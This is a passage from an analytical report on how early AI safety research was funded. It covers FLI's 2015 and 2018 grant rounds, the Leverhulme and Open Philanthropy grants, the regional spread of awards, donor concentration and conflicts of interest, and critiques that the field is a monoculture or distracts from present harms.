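K&L Gates, a law firm based in Pittsburgh, gave Carnegie Mellon University $10 million in November 2016. Carnegie Mellon University's *K&L Gates, CMU Create $10 Million Endowment To Study Ethical Issues* (2016) announces two professorships, three doctoral fellowships and a conference every two years. Some of the money was for undergraduate scholarships and prizes. Markoff (2016) described the result in *The New York Times* as a new research centre.

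The gift was almost twice the $5.6 million with which CHAI began, but it was an endowment, which the university invests so that it can spend the income. American universities typically spend 4% to 5% of an endowment each year, which would give $400,000 to $500,000 from the full $10 million. CHAI had $1.1 million a year from Open Philanthropy alone, but it had to find more money after five years, while Carnegie Mellon's endowment would last indefinitely.

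The endowment also took time to have an effect. The university named the first two professors seventeen months after the gift (Carnegie Mellon University, 2018). They were Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist who had taught there since 1997, and Molly Wright Steenson, a design scholar who had joined in 2015. The gift may have given both more time for ethics, but the appointments added nobody to the faculty.

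The first conference, in April 2018, was about equity, trust, governance and human agency. The initiative still exists, and its current page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Ethics in Computational Technologies*, lists fairness, accountability and people's autonomy among its concerns. These subjects are part of AI safety only if the term is defined broadly. André Platzer's verification project, also at the university, was more directly related to AI safety.

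### The MIT and Harvard fund

The largest sum came on 10 January 2017, when a group of donors announced a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, with the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society as its founding academic institutions. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) lists the contributions. Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, and Omidyar Network, an investment firm created by the founder of eBay, each committed $10 million. The Knight Foundation committed $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta each committed $1 million.

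The Miami Foundation held the initiative's $27 million, and a board of donors and the two institutions, the MIT Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center, would distribute it. Joi Ito, who directed the Media Lab, told MIT News in *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* that they had decided to create "a dynamic network" instead of an institution. AI Impacts was therefore wrong to call the initiative a centre at the Media Lab. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*, the two institutions received $5.9 million of the first round of grants. They planned to begin with the quality of news and information, criminal justice, and self-driving cars.

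Some related research was already under way at MIT. Iyad Rahwan's group studied moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, and Cynthia Breazeal's group studied the ethics of interaction between people and robots. The fund also planned to have Max Tegmark of FLI as an adviser. But its priorities were harms from systems already in use, such as bias in decisions about loans or prison sentences. Counting its $27 million as AI safety funding would make the field look several times larger than it was.

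### Continental Europe, Japan and China

There is little sign of comparable programmes in continental Europe, and none in Japan or China. The clearest European examples are the projects FLI funded at Padova and IDSIA in Switzerland. In 2018 Everitt and colleagues compared the field's research agendas, all of which came from organisations in the United States, Britain and Australia.

This is only moderately good evidence of absence, because Everitt and colleagues were looking for work on artificial general intelligence and mostly cited publications in English. European and Asian computer scientists who worked on verification or robot ethics would not have appeared in their comparison, just as the Navy's project did not. By the end of 2016, these countries seem to have had no university group that described its subject as the safety of very capable AI.

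## How was the money spread across countries and regions?

Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area together received 53% of the money FLI awarded in 2015. Most of the rest went elsewhere in the United States, and only three of the 37 awards went to institutions outside the United States and Britain. The shares below are based on the host FLI listed for each award, even if the researcher worked somewhere else.

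### The 2015 awards

| Country | Awards | Amount | Share | Share without Oxford's centre grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28 | $4,076,016 | 60.8% | 78.3% |
| United Kingdom | 6 | $2,058,632 | 30.7% | 10.7% |
| Italy | 1 | $275,000 | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Switzerland | 1 | $196,650 | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Australia | 1 | $98,532 | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| **Total** | **37** | **$6,704,830** | **100%** | **100%** |

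Britain's share depends heavily on the panel's decision to fund Nick Bostrom's AI strategy centre, which accounts for 73% of the British money. Without it, Britain's share falls from 31% to 11%. If the panel had given the same amount to an American centre instead, the United States would have received 83% of the total and Britain 8%. FLI had money for only one or two centres, so any country that won one would have looked important.

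The other five British awards averaged about $112,000, compared with $146,000 for the American ones. All six British awards went to institutions in Oxford or Cambridge, and none went to London or Edinburgh, which also had well-known AI departments.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted six host countries on three continents, but its own list of hosts covers only five countries. The sixth is probably Finland. Kaj Sotala's award went through Theiss Research in California, but *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?* (Creighton, 2019) places him in Finland. FLI did not name the six countries, so it may instead have counted the country of another recipient's collaborator. Moving Sotala's award to Finland would lower the American share only from 60.8% to 60.5%.

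### California's weight

California received 44% of the money that went to the United States and 27% of the total. About two-thirds of California's share went to universities and the rest to nonprofits.

| Location | Awards | Amount | Share of US money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: Stanford and Berkeley | 7 | $1,163,068 | 28.5% |
| California: four nonprofits | 6 | $630,817 | 15.5% |
| Pennsylvania: Carnegie Mellon | 2 | $400,000 | 9.8% |
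| Eleven other states | 13 | $1,882,131 | 46.2% |

Two of the nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality, were in Berkeley and did their own work. They received $411,067. The other two, Theiss Research and Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, handled money for researchers, such as Sotala, who could live anywhere. Without those two, California's share of the American money falls to 39%.

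The remaining 15 American awards went to 14 universities in 12 states, and most were for $200,000 or less. Massachusetts, where FLI's volunteers lived, received only Harvard's $200,000. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where FLI's president Max Tegmark taught, received nothing.

### Did Britain or the United States receive more?

Two larger grants change the split between countries. The Leverhulme Trust gave Cambridge about $15 million over ten years, including about $1.5 million for Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley's new centre $5.56 million over five years. With these grants added to the 2015 awards, Britain was committed more money in total, but the United States was committed more per year.

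| Source | US, total | UK, total | US, per year | UK, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI awards, spread over three years | $4.076m | $2.059m | $1.359m | $0.686m |
| Leverhulme grant, ten years | $1.500m | $13.500m | $0.150m | $1.350m |
| Berkeley centre, five years | $5.556m | – | $1.111m | – |
| **Total** | **$11.132m** | **$15.559m** | **$2.620m** | **$2.036m** |
| **Share of all the money** | **41%** | **57%** | **54%** | **42%** |

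Italy, Switzerland and Australia share the remaining 2% of the total, or 4% of the annual amount.

The two rankings differ because the British money had to last longer. The Leverhulme grant makes up 55% of the total commitment but only 31% of the annual amount. If the payments were even, the three sources would have provided roughly the following each year:

| Period | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Until August 2018, with all three sources paying | $2.04m | $2.62m |
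| September 2018 to August 2021 | $1.35m | $1.26m |
| September 2021 to 2026 | $1.35m | $0.15m |

Britain's lead in the total comes from the later years. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Berkeley centre with a larger grant, so American funding did not really collapse in 2021. The annual figures are therefore better for judging how many researchers each country could employ at the start, while the totals are better for judging how long the first donors had promised to pay. The FLI awards mattered most in 2016, because the Berkeley centre opened only in August and most Leverhulme researchers were not due to start until April 2017.

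A bigger problem is that much of the Leverhulme centre's research was on topics other than AI safety, such as the stories people tell about AI. Britain leads by total commitment only if at least two-thirds of its $13.5 million counts as AI safety. On the broad reading, five or six of the centre's nine early topics qualify, which would put Britain about level with the United States at best. On the narrow reading, perhaps a fifth of the whole grant qualifies, and half of that fifth is Berkeley's. Britain's share of the total then drops to 23%, against 73% for the United States.

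The broad reading used for Cambridge should also apply to American programmes. The US Navy's $7.5 million project on moral robots would then count, and the United States would lead by a wide margin. The claim that Britain received most of the early money therefore depends on which grants are counted and how.

### The regions that received nothing

No institution in Asia, Africa, Latin America or the Middle East received money from any of the three sources. In continental Europe, only Padova and the Swiss laboratory IDSIA did, unless one counts Sotala in Finland. Canada also received nothing, which is the most surprising absence because Yoshua Bengio worked in Montreal and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, worked in Alberta.

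This is partly because universities in these countries could not apply for most of the money. The Leverhulme Trust accepted bids only from British universities, so a foreign university could take part only as a partner. Open Philanthropy negotiated the Berkeley grant with a professor it already knew. These two grants make up three-quarters of the combined total. Only FLI's competition was open to a university in Tokyo or São Paulo that wanted to lead its own project.

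### Did researchers elsewhere apply?

Tegmark wrote that applications had come "from around the world", but FLI published no breakdown by country. Open Philanthropy had read the proposals but could not share the rejected ones. Success rates therefore cannot be compared across countries or regions. Africa received no grants, which could mean that nobody there applied or that the panel rejected every African proposal.

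We can infer little from a single country winning nothing, because about one application in eight succeeded. If every application had the same chance, a country that sent *n* applications would win nothing with probability (7/8)ⁿ.

| Applications from one country | Chance of no award |
|---|---|
| 5 | 51% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 40 | 0.5% |

A country that sent ten applications of average quality would have had a one-in-four chance of receiving no funding. Bad luck could easily explain Canada's absence, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the absence of all of Asia, unless very few people there applied.

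Institutions outside the United States faced slightly stricter rules. They had to show that they were equivalent to an American nonprofit and comply with the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law. The Future of Life Institute said that showing equivalence would involve providing the institution's founding law or charter, a list of key staff and board members and, for a public university, a signed affidavit. These requirements probably did little to discourage first-round applicants, who did not yet need an institution.

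Time may have been a bigger obstacle. Applicants had 38 days, which included the Lunar New Year holiday in China and Korea. Someone who heard about the competition late and had never thought about AI safety had little time to find a suitable idea.

### Was language the obstacle?

The United States, Britain and Australia received 93% of the 2015 money. FLI accepted proposals only in English, but it promised not to penalise applicants for whom it was a second language, and planned to encourage reviewers to be accommodating. The winners in Padova and at IDSIA both worked in Italian-speaking areas.

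English was also the normal language of AI conferences and journals, so a computer scientist in Beijing or Tokyo would have had plenty of practice writing in it. Language was probably a greater disadvantage in law and public policy, where more scholars publish in their own language. Language doesn't explain why Canada, Ireland, Singapore and India won nothing, since researchers in all four routinely write in English.

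### Did the money follow existing AI departments?

Within the United States, the money partly followed existing strength in AI. Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, which had some of the strongest AI departments in the world, won nine of the 22 awards to American universities. FLI wanted experts in verification, machine learning and planning, so a university without them had little to offer except in law, ethics and economics.

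The explanation works less well across countries. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, a study of three decades of publications, describes the United States and China as the field's two poles. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that China now leads in AI publications and citations, and that it produced 41 of the hundred most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. China was weaker in 2015, but it had far more AI researchers than Switzerland, which won an award.

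Even a strong department needed someone who wanted to work on safety before it could attract funding for it. Bengio's laboratory in Montreal was one of the world's best in 2015, but Open Philanthropy did not fund safety research there until 2017, after his students had started meeting to discuss it. The money came quickly once people there were interested, which suggests that Canada had lacked interested researchers rather than capable ones.

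### How much did personal networks matter?

At least 14 of the 37 winners had attended the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute's published biographies of participants. These 14 received $3.57 million, or 53% of the money. If Bostrom's centre is excluded, the other 13 received 40% of the remaining money.

The participants also succeeded more often than other applicants. Even if all 79 had applied, their success rate would have been 18% (14 of 79), compared with about 10% for everyone else. Many participants were donors or company executives with no reason to apply, so the real gap must have been wider.

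This doesn't prove favouritism, because FLI had invited leading researchers, who tend to win grants. The conference could also have helped them in innocent ways. They had spent three days discussing what safety research might look like and had met the people who then wrote the research priorities, while everyone else had to rely on documents.

None of the participants whose biographies FLI published listed a current post at an institution in Asia, Africa or Latin America. Even Francesca Rossi, the Padova professor who received the Italian award, attended the conference while on a fellowship at Harvard, close to FLI's volunteers.

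An invitation did not guarantee a grant, however, and was not required for one. Sutton and Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, both attended but are not among the winners. Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA and Benjamin Rubinstein of Melbourne won grants but are not listed as participants. IDSIA had an older link to the subject through Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind who did attend. He had written his doctoral thesis there on theoretical models of superintelligent machines.

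FLI's call also reached people well outside its own circle. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main international society for computing, published the terms and the deadline. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had been at the Puerto Rico conference, forwarded the call to a mailing list on 6 February (Hibbard 2015, *Request for proposals*). Readers of his message had 23 days to apply, while Hibbard had already been thinking about the conference's subject for at least a month.

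Wider patterns of scientific collaboration may also have mattered. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* compares actual links between countries with what chance would produce, and finds that Britain and Germany became more closely integrated only with the United States, and developing countries only with China. News of an American competition would reach British researchers sooner than Brazilian ones. But Germany had the same kind of tie as Britain and won nothing. Britain also had the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, whose staff already knew FLI's founders.

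Personal networks are the best supported of these explanations, although the missing applications could still change that. If hardly anybody in Asia applied, networks mattered mainly because they determined who heard about the competition in time and took it seriously. If many people there did apply, the reviewers' choices would need more explanation.

### FLI's second round

The ten awards in FLI's 2018 competition went to hosts in only three countries (awards listed in Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*).

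| Country | Awards by listed host | Amount | Share | Share after two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | $1,054,289 | 52.7% | 38.9% |
| United Kingdom | 3 | $669,747 | 33.5% | 36.3% |
| Australia | 1 | $276,000 | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| Spain | 0 | – | – | 11.0% |

The last column covers only ten awards, so one or two listed hosts can distort the country totals. Allan Dafoe's $276,000 appears under Yale but supported his AI governance programme at Oxford. José Hernández-Orallo's $220,000 appears under Cambridge, although his contact address was at a Spanish university. If Dafoe's award is counted in Britain and Hernández-Orallo's in Spain, the totals for the United States and Britain are almost equal.

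Britain's share no longer depended on a centre grant. In 2015 it had received only 11% of the first round excluding that grant, and now it received about a third without one. One award went to The Anh Han at Teesside University, far from the established institutes, to study what would make competing AI developers keep agreements about safety. Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University received as much as Dafoe.

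The list of countries still became shorter. Narrowing the subject to very capable AI probably contributed, because it excluded many specialists in ordinary reliability who could have applied from almost anywhere. Chance could also affect the results more. With 10 winners among 181 applicants, a country that sent 20 average applications had about a 32% chance of winning nothing.

### The distribution since 2019

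Research on AI safety has since spread far beyond the places that won the first grants. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, counts English-language articles with at least one author from a given country. ETO's *AI safety* gives these figures for 2019 to 2024:

| Country | Articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
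|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 |

China and Germany received nothing from the early grants but are now among the largest producers. The United States leads China by less than two to one, and China's output has grown much faster.

These shares are not directly comparable with those for 2015. ETO counts papers instead of dollars, and an article with American and Chinese authors counts for both countries. Some articles have no information about where their authors worked, which lowers every country's share. The American figures imply a world total of about 56,000 articles in six years, so the count must include a lot of work on present-day systems. A count of research on very capable AI alone could look quite different. Limiting the search to English probably makes China's contribution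 look smaller than it is.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* finds that, even on this broad count, Chinese researchers are less prominent in AI safety than in AI as a whole. This is consistent with 2015, when the size of a country's AI research poorly predicted its share of safety grants. China's gap may close if its safety research keeps growing at its recent rate.

For grants, the Alignment Project is a better comparison for FLI's first competition. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, launched the project in July 2025. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The 60 winning projects came from eight countries, according to the British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

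| | FLI, 2015 | Alignment Project, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 300 | More than 800 |
| Countries of applicants | Not published | 42 |
| Awards | 37 | 60 |
| Countries of winners | 5 by listed host | 8 |
| Awards per winning country | 7.4 | 7.5 |

By this simple measure, the awards were hardly more spread out in 2026 than in 2015. At least 34 of the countries with applicants won no awards. Many of them probably had only a few applications, so this doesn't necessarily indicate bias. But it makes FLI's short list of countries look less unusual, because a competition can attract applicants worldwide and still fund projects in only a few countries.

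Canada was probably one of the eight countries, since the winners included LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded. The AI Security Institute planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026, but its publication *The Alignment Project* now states that a similar programme is unlikely that year.

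## Who paid for the field, and how did that shape it?

Two donors, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, paid for most of the university research on AI safety in 2016. The best figures come from Sebastian Farquhar, whose estimates AI Impacts published in February 2017. He put the whole field's spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. His budgets for individual programmes divide as follows:

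| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | $0.80m (46%) | $0.93m (28%) | $2.85m (43%) |
| Nonprofits | $0.95m (54%) | $1.65m (50%) | $2.09m (32%) |
| Companies | – | $0.70m (21%) | $1.60m (24%) |

All the university money in 2014 and 2015 was at Oxford. In 2015 the universities' share fell because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) grew quickly and companies began to hire safety researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), meanwhile, added only the first $130,000 for its joint centre with Cambridge. The share recovered in 2016 as winners of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) competition began to spend their grants, though Oxford still accounted for almost half of the university total.

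The kind of university work changed too. Farquhar lists no technical work at universities before 2016, because he counted FHI's whole budget as strategy even though FHI did some technical research. For 2016 he lists $1.21 million of technical work at universities, all but $50,000 of it from FLI grants.

### How reliable are the estimates?

Farquhar counted only the self-identified AI safety community. If safety was only part of an organisation's work, he estimated the proportion from its projects. He tried to count money when the work happened rather than when a donor announced the funding.

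The company figures are the weakest. Farquhar guessed, partly from conversations, how much time individual researchers spent on safety, and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including computing. He estimated that Google's DeepMind spent $1 million in 2016, based on one established researcher and three new hires, but noted that most of the new people had arrived right at the end of the year. The estimate seems to include a full year's cost for people who had worked there only a few weeks. If DeepMind's spending had stayed at its 2015 level of $400,000, the universities' share for 2016 would rise to 48% and the companies' would fall to 17%.

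He also counted OpenAI as a company, although it was then a nonprofit. Moving it would raise the nonprofits' share to 39%.

Farquhar assumed that every winner of an FLI grant spent none of it in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. A delay is plausible because universities take months to release money and hire people. But the grants began in September 2015, and some professors could have started at once. If the winners spent a third of the money assumed for 2016 in the last four months of 2015 instead, the universities' share for 2015 would be about 37% rather than 28%.

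Farquhar's figures omit Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which had almost £1 million a year and devoted two of its ten research areas to AI. Counting a fifth of its budget would add roughly $260,000 and bring the universities' share for 2016 to about 46%. The figures also omit Marcus Hutter's group in Canberra and three FLI winners who worked on legal liability, autonomous weapons and the future of jobs. Those three are probably missing because Farquhar left out near-term policy.

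His commentary doesn't always match his figures. He wrote that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes in 2016, but his list has only 45 entries, and several organisations appear more than once. He also wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% that year, but the entries he labelled as strategy grew by about 60%.

Even with these corrections, spending grew fast from a very low level, and universities probably accounted for between two-fifths and half of it in 2016. The data are too rough for a difference of two or three percentage points between sectors to be meaningful.

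### How few donors were there?

About 71% of the university spending in Farquhar's 2016 figures came through FLI's competition. Musk and Open Philanthropy were its only funders. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

The results differ somewhat when measured by commitments, because the Leverhulme Trust promised Cambridge a large sum over a long period. The table combines FLI's 2015 awards with the Leverhulme grant and Open Philanthropy's first grant to Berkeley. Its figures include the $750,000 that went to nonprofits and are based on the assumption that FLI awarded all of Open Philanthropy's contribution.

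| Donor | Committed in 2015–16 | Share | Share if a fifth of the Leverhulme grant was for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Trust | $15.0m | 55% | 20% |
| Open Philanthropy | $6.7m | 25% | 44% |
| Elon Musk | $5.5m | 20% | 36% |

In the last column, which uses the narrow reading of what the Leverhulme centre studied, two donors provided four-fifths of the money. Including the Templeton World Charity Foundation's grant to CSER and the European Research Council's grant to FHI would lower that share, but only part of the research they funded was about AI.

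The number of large donors then shrank. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy that Musk was now concentrating on OpenAI, and that he knew of no other private funder of similar size. Daniel Dewey, who had left FHI to run Open Philanthropy's AI programme, reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that few others had appeared. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, puts Open Philanthropy's total funding for the field at $330 million by 2023 and calls it the main grantmaker.

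### Why did Open Philanthropy favour universities?

Dewey argued that nobody can run several experiments on the long-term future to see which policy works, but a funder can observe whether a field is growing and its research is improving. He also thought the world would handle very capable AI better if experts had already spent years criticising one another's work.

A technical field needs professors to supervise students, students interested in the subject, and meetings where they can exchange ideas. Each is hard to get without the others, but a centre can provide all of them at once. Computer science departments also already had people with the right skills. Dewey was much less sure how to build a field of AI strategy, because no existing discipline combined the necessary knowledge of politics, history and machine learning.

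When Open Philanthropy funded the Berkeley centre, it also cited research on the growth of earlier fields. Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved to Open Philanthropy from MIRI, published that research in 2017 as *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. His most thorough case study was of bioethics.

In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly left to others. The Rockefeller Foundation helped fund the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute at Georgetown University. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. These centres could supply experts when courts and government commissions needed them. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984,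 84% required one.

Muehlhauser concluded that the obvious ways to build an academic field, such as centres, fellowships, courses and conferences, often work. He chose his cases partly because they resembled AI safety and partly because good histories of them existed, so they cannot show how often such efforts fail. He also thought early donors to bioethics were lucky to get so much influence for their money.

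Two of his less successful cases probably mattered as much. Supporters of cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology courted the public before they had done much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists became hostile, which may have stunted both fields. AI safety had faced a similar risk because it had a bestselling book and alarming headlines but few papers that a computer scientist would read. A centre under Stuart Russell was a sensible way to avoid the same outcome.

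The bioethics case also shows that a donor who pays for a field's first centres can influence how people define its problems long after the first grants end. The Kennedy Institute's early staff wrote a standard textbook, and generations of medical students learned to discuss ethics in its terms because the doctors had no alternative to offer.

### How close were the funders to the applicants?

GiveWell, which then shared staff with Open Philanthropy, disclosed many connections between those staff and people who applied to FLI's competition:

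| Connection | Organisation | Awards in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Beckstead, who took part in decisions on the grant, had worked at FHI and was still a research associate there | FHI | $1,727,212 |
| Muehlhauser had been MIRI's executive director, and his successor shared a house with two GiveWell analysts | MIRI | $299,310 |
| Beckstead was a trustee | Centre for Effective Altruism | $119,670 |

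These three organisations won $2.15 million, or 32% of the money. Excluding the money for the Oxford–Cambridge strategy centre, their share was 12%. GiveWell also reported that one applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several staff, and that another was a long-standing GiveWell donor.

Dewey's position was the most awkward. He was a research fellow at FHI while he helped to run the competition in which FHI won the largest award, and he was a friend and former colleague of Beckstead. His role didn't necessarily give him a say in choosing the winners, and nothing in GiveWell's account suggests that he influenced the award. But GiveWell doesn't say whether he stayed out of discussions about FHI.

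The main safeguard was the expert panel. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had been choosing the winners. Open Philanthropy also made the connections public, which many private donors would not have done. GiveWell does not describe any recusals, although public research agencies normally require people with a connection to an applicant to leave the decision to others.

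The panel did less to guard against favoritism than it might have. Its members were anonymous, so outsiders could not check their connections. Open Philanthropy's representatives also attended the final meeting, where they focused on the proposals whose funding depended on how much Open Philanthropy contributed. GiveWell doesn't name those proposals, so outsiders can't tell whether applicants with connections benefited.

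Connections would have been hard to avoid entirely in a field with about a dozen specialists, but they continued as the field grew. Beckstead investigated Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI in 2017 and 2018 and the 2021 renewal of its support for Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) doesn't repeat the disclosure about his former job, though it criticises FHI frankly. Junior researchers at FHI had little guidance, and much of the institute's most important work depended on Nick Bostrom, whose own research already had funding.

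### Did a small network set the questions?

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what it knows. They examined four activities, according to Princeton CITP, a university technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the research: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the team found that the community had close networks, relied heavily on trust and reputation, and had considerable influence over policy for its small size. The team also saw a risk that everyone in it would come to think alike.

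Campos and Schiff report a similar criticism, that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". They add that Open Philanthropy's money let it express its strategic preferences and ideology in many ways. They argue that donors' opinions carry particular weight in this field because evidence that could correct them is scarce. A funder that wants to prevent a catastrophe may never learn whether a grant helped, whereas an environmental charity can test the water in a river.

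*Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further and describes an insular community with overlapping funding networks that grew up mainly outside universities. That last point fits 2015 better than 2016, when universities did about two-fifths of the work. The paper also cites an argument by Gebru and Torres (2024) that the movement's intellectual roots lie partly in the eugenics tradition. Whether or not that history is right, it is little help in judging André Platzer's proofs about braking cars or Thomas Dietterich's alarms for unfamiliar objects.

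Defenders can point to outside review. Most of the money committed in 2015 and 2016 went through two competitions. FLI's had an expert panel, and the Leverhulme Trust's was run by people with no particular interest in AI. Even if only a fifth of the Leverhulme grant is counted, the two competitions provided 64% of the money in the table of donors. But Open Philanthropy negotiated its own grants to Berkeley, Montreal and Oxford, and negotiated grants became more important after 2016. Dewey called some of them "relationship-based grants". His team spent a lot of time with professors and students because its interests were "a little bit unusual" and hard to explain in a public call. One of its main tests was whether the work would be useful if human-level AI arrived within about 20 years.

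Karnofsky himself worried that close advisers and the effective altruism community had created an "echo chamber". In early 2016 his team asked 35 AI researchers outside its circle, including likely sceptics, for their opinions and spoke to 25 of them. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. However, a few prominent researchers it thought might be very sceptical declined to talk, and people may be polite about a cause when a potential funder asks about it.

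The breadth of the 2015 awards is better evidence for the defenders, because it shows that two donors worried about superintelligence were willing to pay for a lot of other work. Only 11 of the 32 project leaders discussed machines that equal or surpass people in all areas, and the winners included lawyers, economists and a specialist in weapons policy. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, also finds a much wider range of risks than existential ones. But it uses a broad definition of AI safety, so it doesn't show what the field's main donors wanted.

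Governments funded some of the field's researchers, so it is only partly true that private donors acted because governments did not, as defenders also say. The European Research Council supported FHI, the Pentagon's research agency supported Russell, and the US Navy paid for the project on moral robots. But none of these programmes was mainly about controlling very capable AI, and Russell's application for a large federal grant almost certainly failed. Karnofsky wrote that interested government funders seemed to face heavy constraints.

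Donors stepped in because public money was scarce, but the scarcity also gave them more influence. A professor who disagreed with Open Philanthropy's priorities had few other places to apply. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe AI systems in 2023, but even that included $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

Dependence on a few funders can also discourage criticism. Two researchers who published a critique of existential risk studies in 2021 said they had lost friends and collaborators over it. They had also disagreed with colleagues about whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. This disagreement shows that some people feared retaliation from funders, but not that any funder punished the two researchers.

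In 2015, donors had some influence over the research questions but did not set them, since researchers proposed a wide range of projects and a panel chose among them. Donors had more control in the following years, as one donor with definite opinions became the main source of money and had its own staff choose the recipients.

### Did the money draw attention from present harms?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls the other main criticism the "distraction argument". According to this argument, a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from harms that already affect people, especially people in marginalised groups.

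Judging by their published summaries, none of the 37 awards made in 2015 was mainly about discrimination by existing systems or about surveillance. Karnofsky wrote publicly that Open Philanthropy would probably do less on unemployment and inequality caused by AI, because such changes would be gradual, and less extreme and less neglected than a catastrophe.

It is harder to show that the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. Musk gave because he was worried about advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy's AI programme was part of its work on global catastrophes. Other donors gave $37 million to present-day ethics within eighteen months of FLI's first awards, through K&L Gates's gift to Carnegie Mellon and the fund for MIT and Harvard. That was three times what Musk and Open Philanthropy had committed to FLI's winners and Berkeley together.

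Later research doesn't suggest that work on AI ethics dwindled either. Roytburg and Miller classified 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,959 purely on ethics, 2,874 purely on safety and 609 on both. Paper counts are only a rough measure of money and attention, and the data start too late to show what the first donors changed.

The study does show that the two communities were largely separate. By its main measure, 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 300 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.5%, so a small group provided much of the contact between the communities. But half of the authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, which makes the division look less absolute.

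Critics may well be right that warnings about extinction distract from other AI problems, since the warnings attract headlines and politicians have limited time for AI. Funding records don't measure attention, so they cannot settle the question. The disagreement is also partly about values, since someone who gives great weight to a small chance of extinction will not regard work on it as a distraction.

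### The funding gap feared for 2018

In February 2017 Farquhar warned of a possible "funding cliff". FLI's first grants and the money for the Oxford–Cambridge strategy centre were due to end in August 2018, and CSER's funding would run out a month later. FLI's competition had paid for most of the university work in 2016, so a large part of the new field could have lost its funding within weeks.

That did not happen, but institutes did much better than individual researchers:

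| Recipient | Money due to end in 2018 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| FHI | Its part of the $1.5m strategy centre grant | Up to £13.4m over three years from Open Philanthropy |
| CSER | £2.9m in three grants | A five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, with matching money from donors |
| Winners of FLI's project grants | $5.2m | $2m from FLI for ten projects, open to everyone |

Oxford received the most. Its Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was spending about £1 million a year in 2017, and most of Open Philanthropy's grant that year went to reserves so that FHI could promise people jobs before other grants arrived. The 2018 awards would have averaged almost £4.5 million a year if FHI had received all of them on schedule. FHI had less freedom with them than with the 2017 grant, because the largest parts were for a training programme, research on biological risks and the governance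 of AI (Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*).

The Berkeley and Leverhulme centres had money for several more years. Open Philanthropy had also begun to support a few professors for longer periods, including Percy Liang at Stanford and Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal. It was also planning fellowships for doctoral students.

Many of the other first-round grantees did face a funding gap. FLI's new awards, spread over three years, came to about $670,000 a year, compared with $1.7 million a year for the first round's project grants. The new round's narrower subject excluded many specialists in ordinary reliability, and anyone who still qualified had to compete with 180 other teams for ten grants.

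## What did the first grants and centres produce?

By the end of 2016, the winners of the 2015 competition had published 43 peer-reviewed papers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report*. The institute also reported that its grants had paid for 15 workshops and five university courses.

### What the counts include

FLI's own list of publications has 42 titles, and not all of them had passed peer review:

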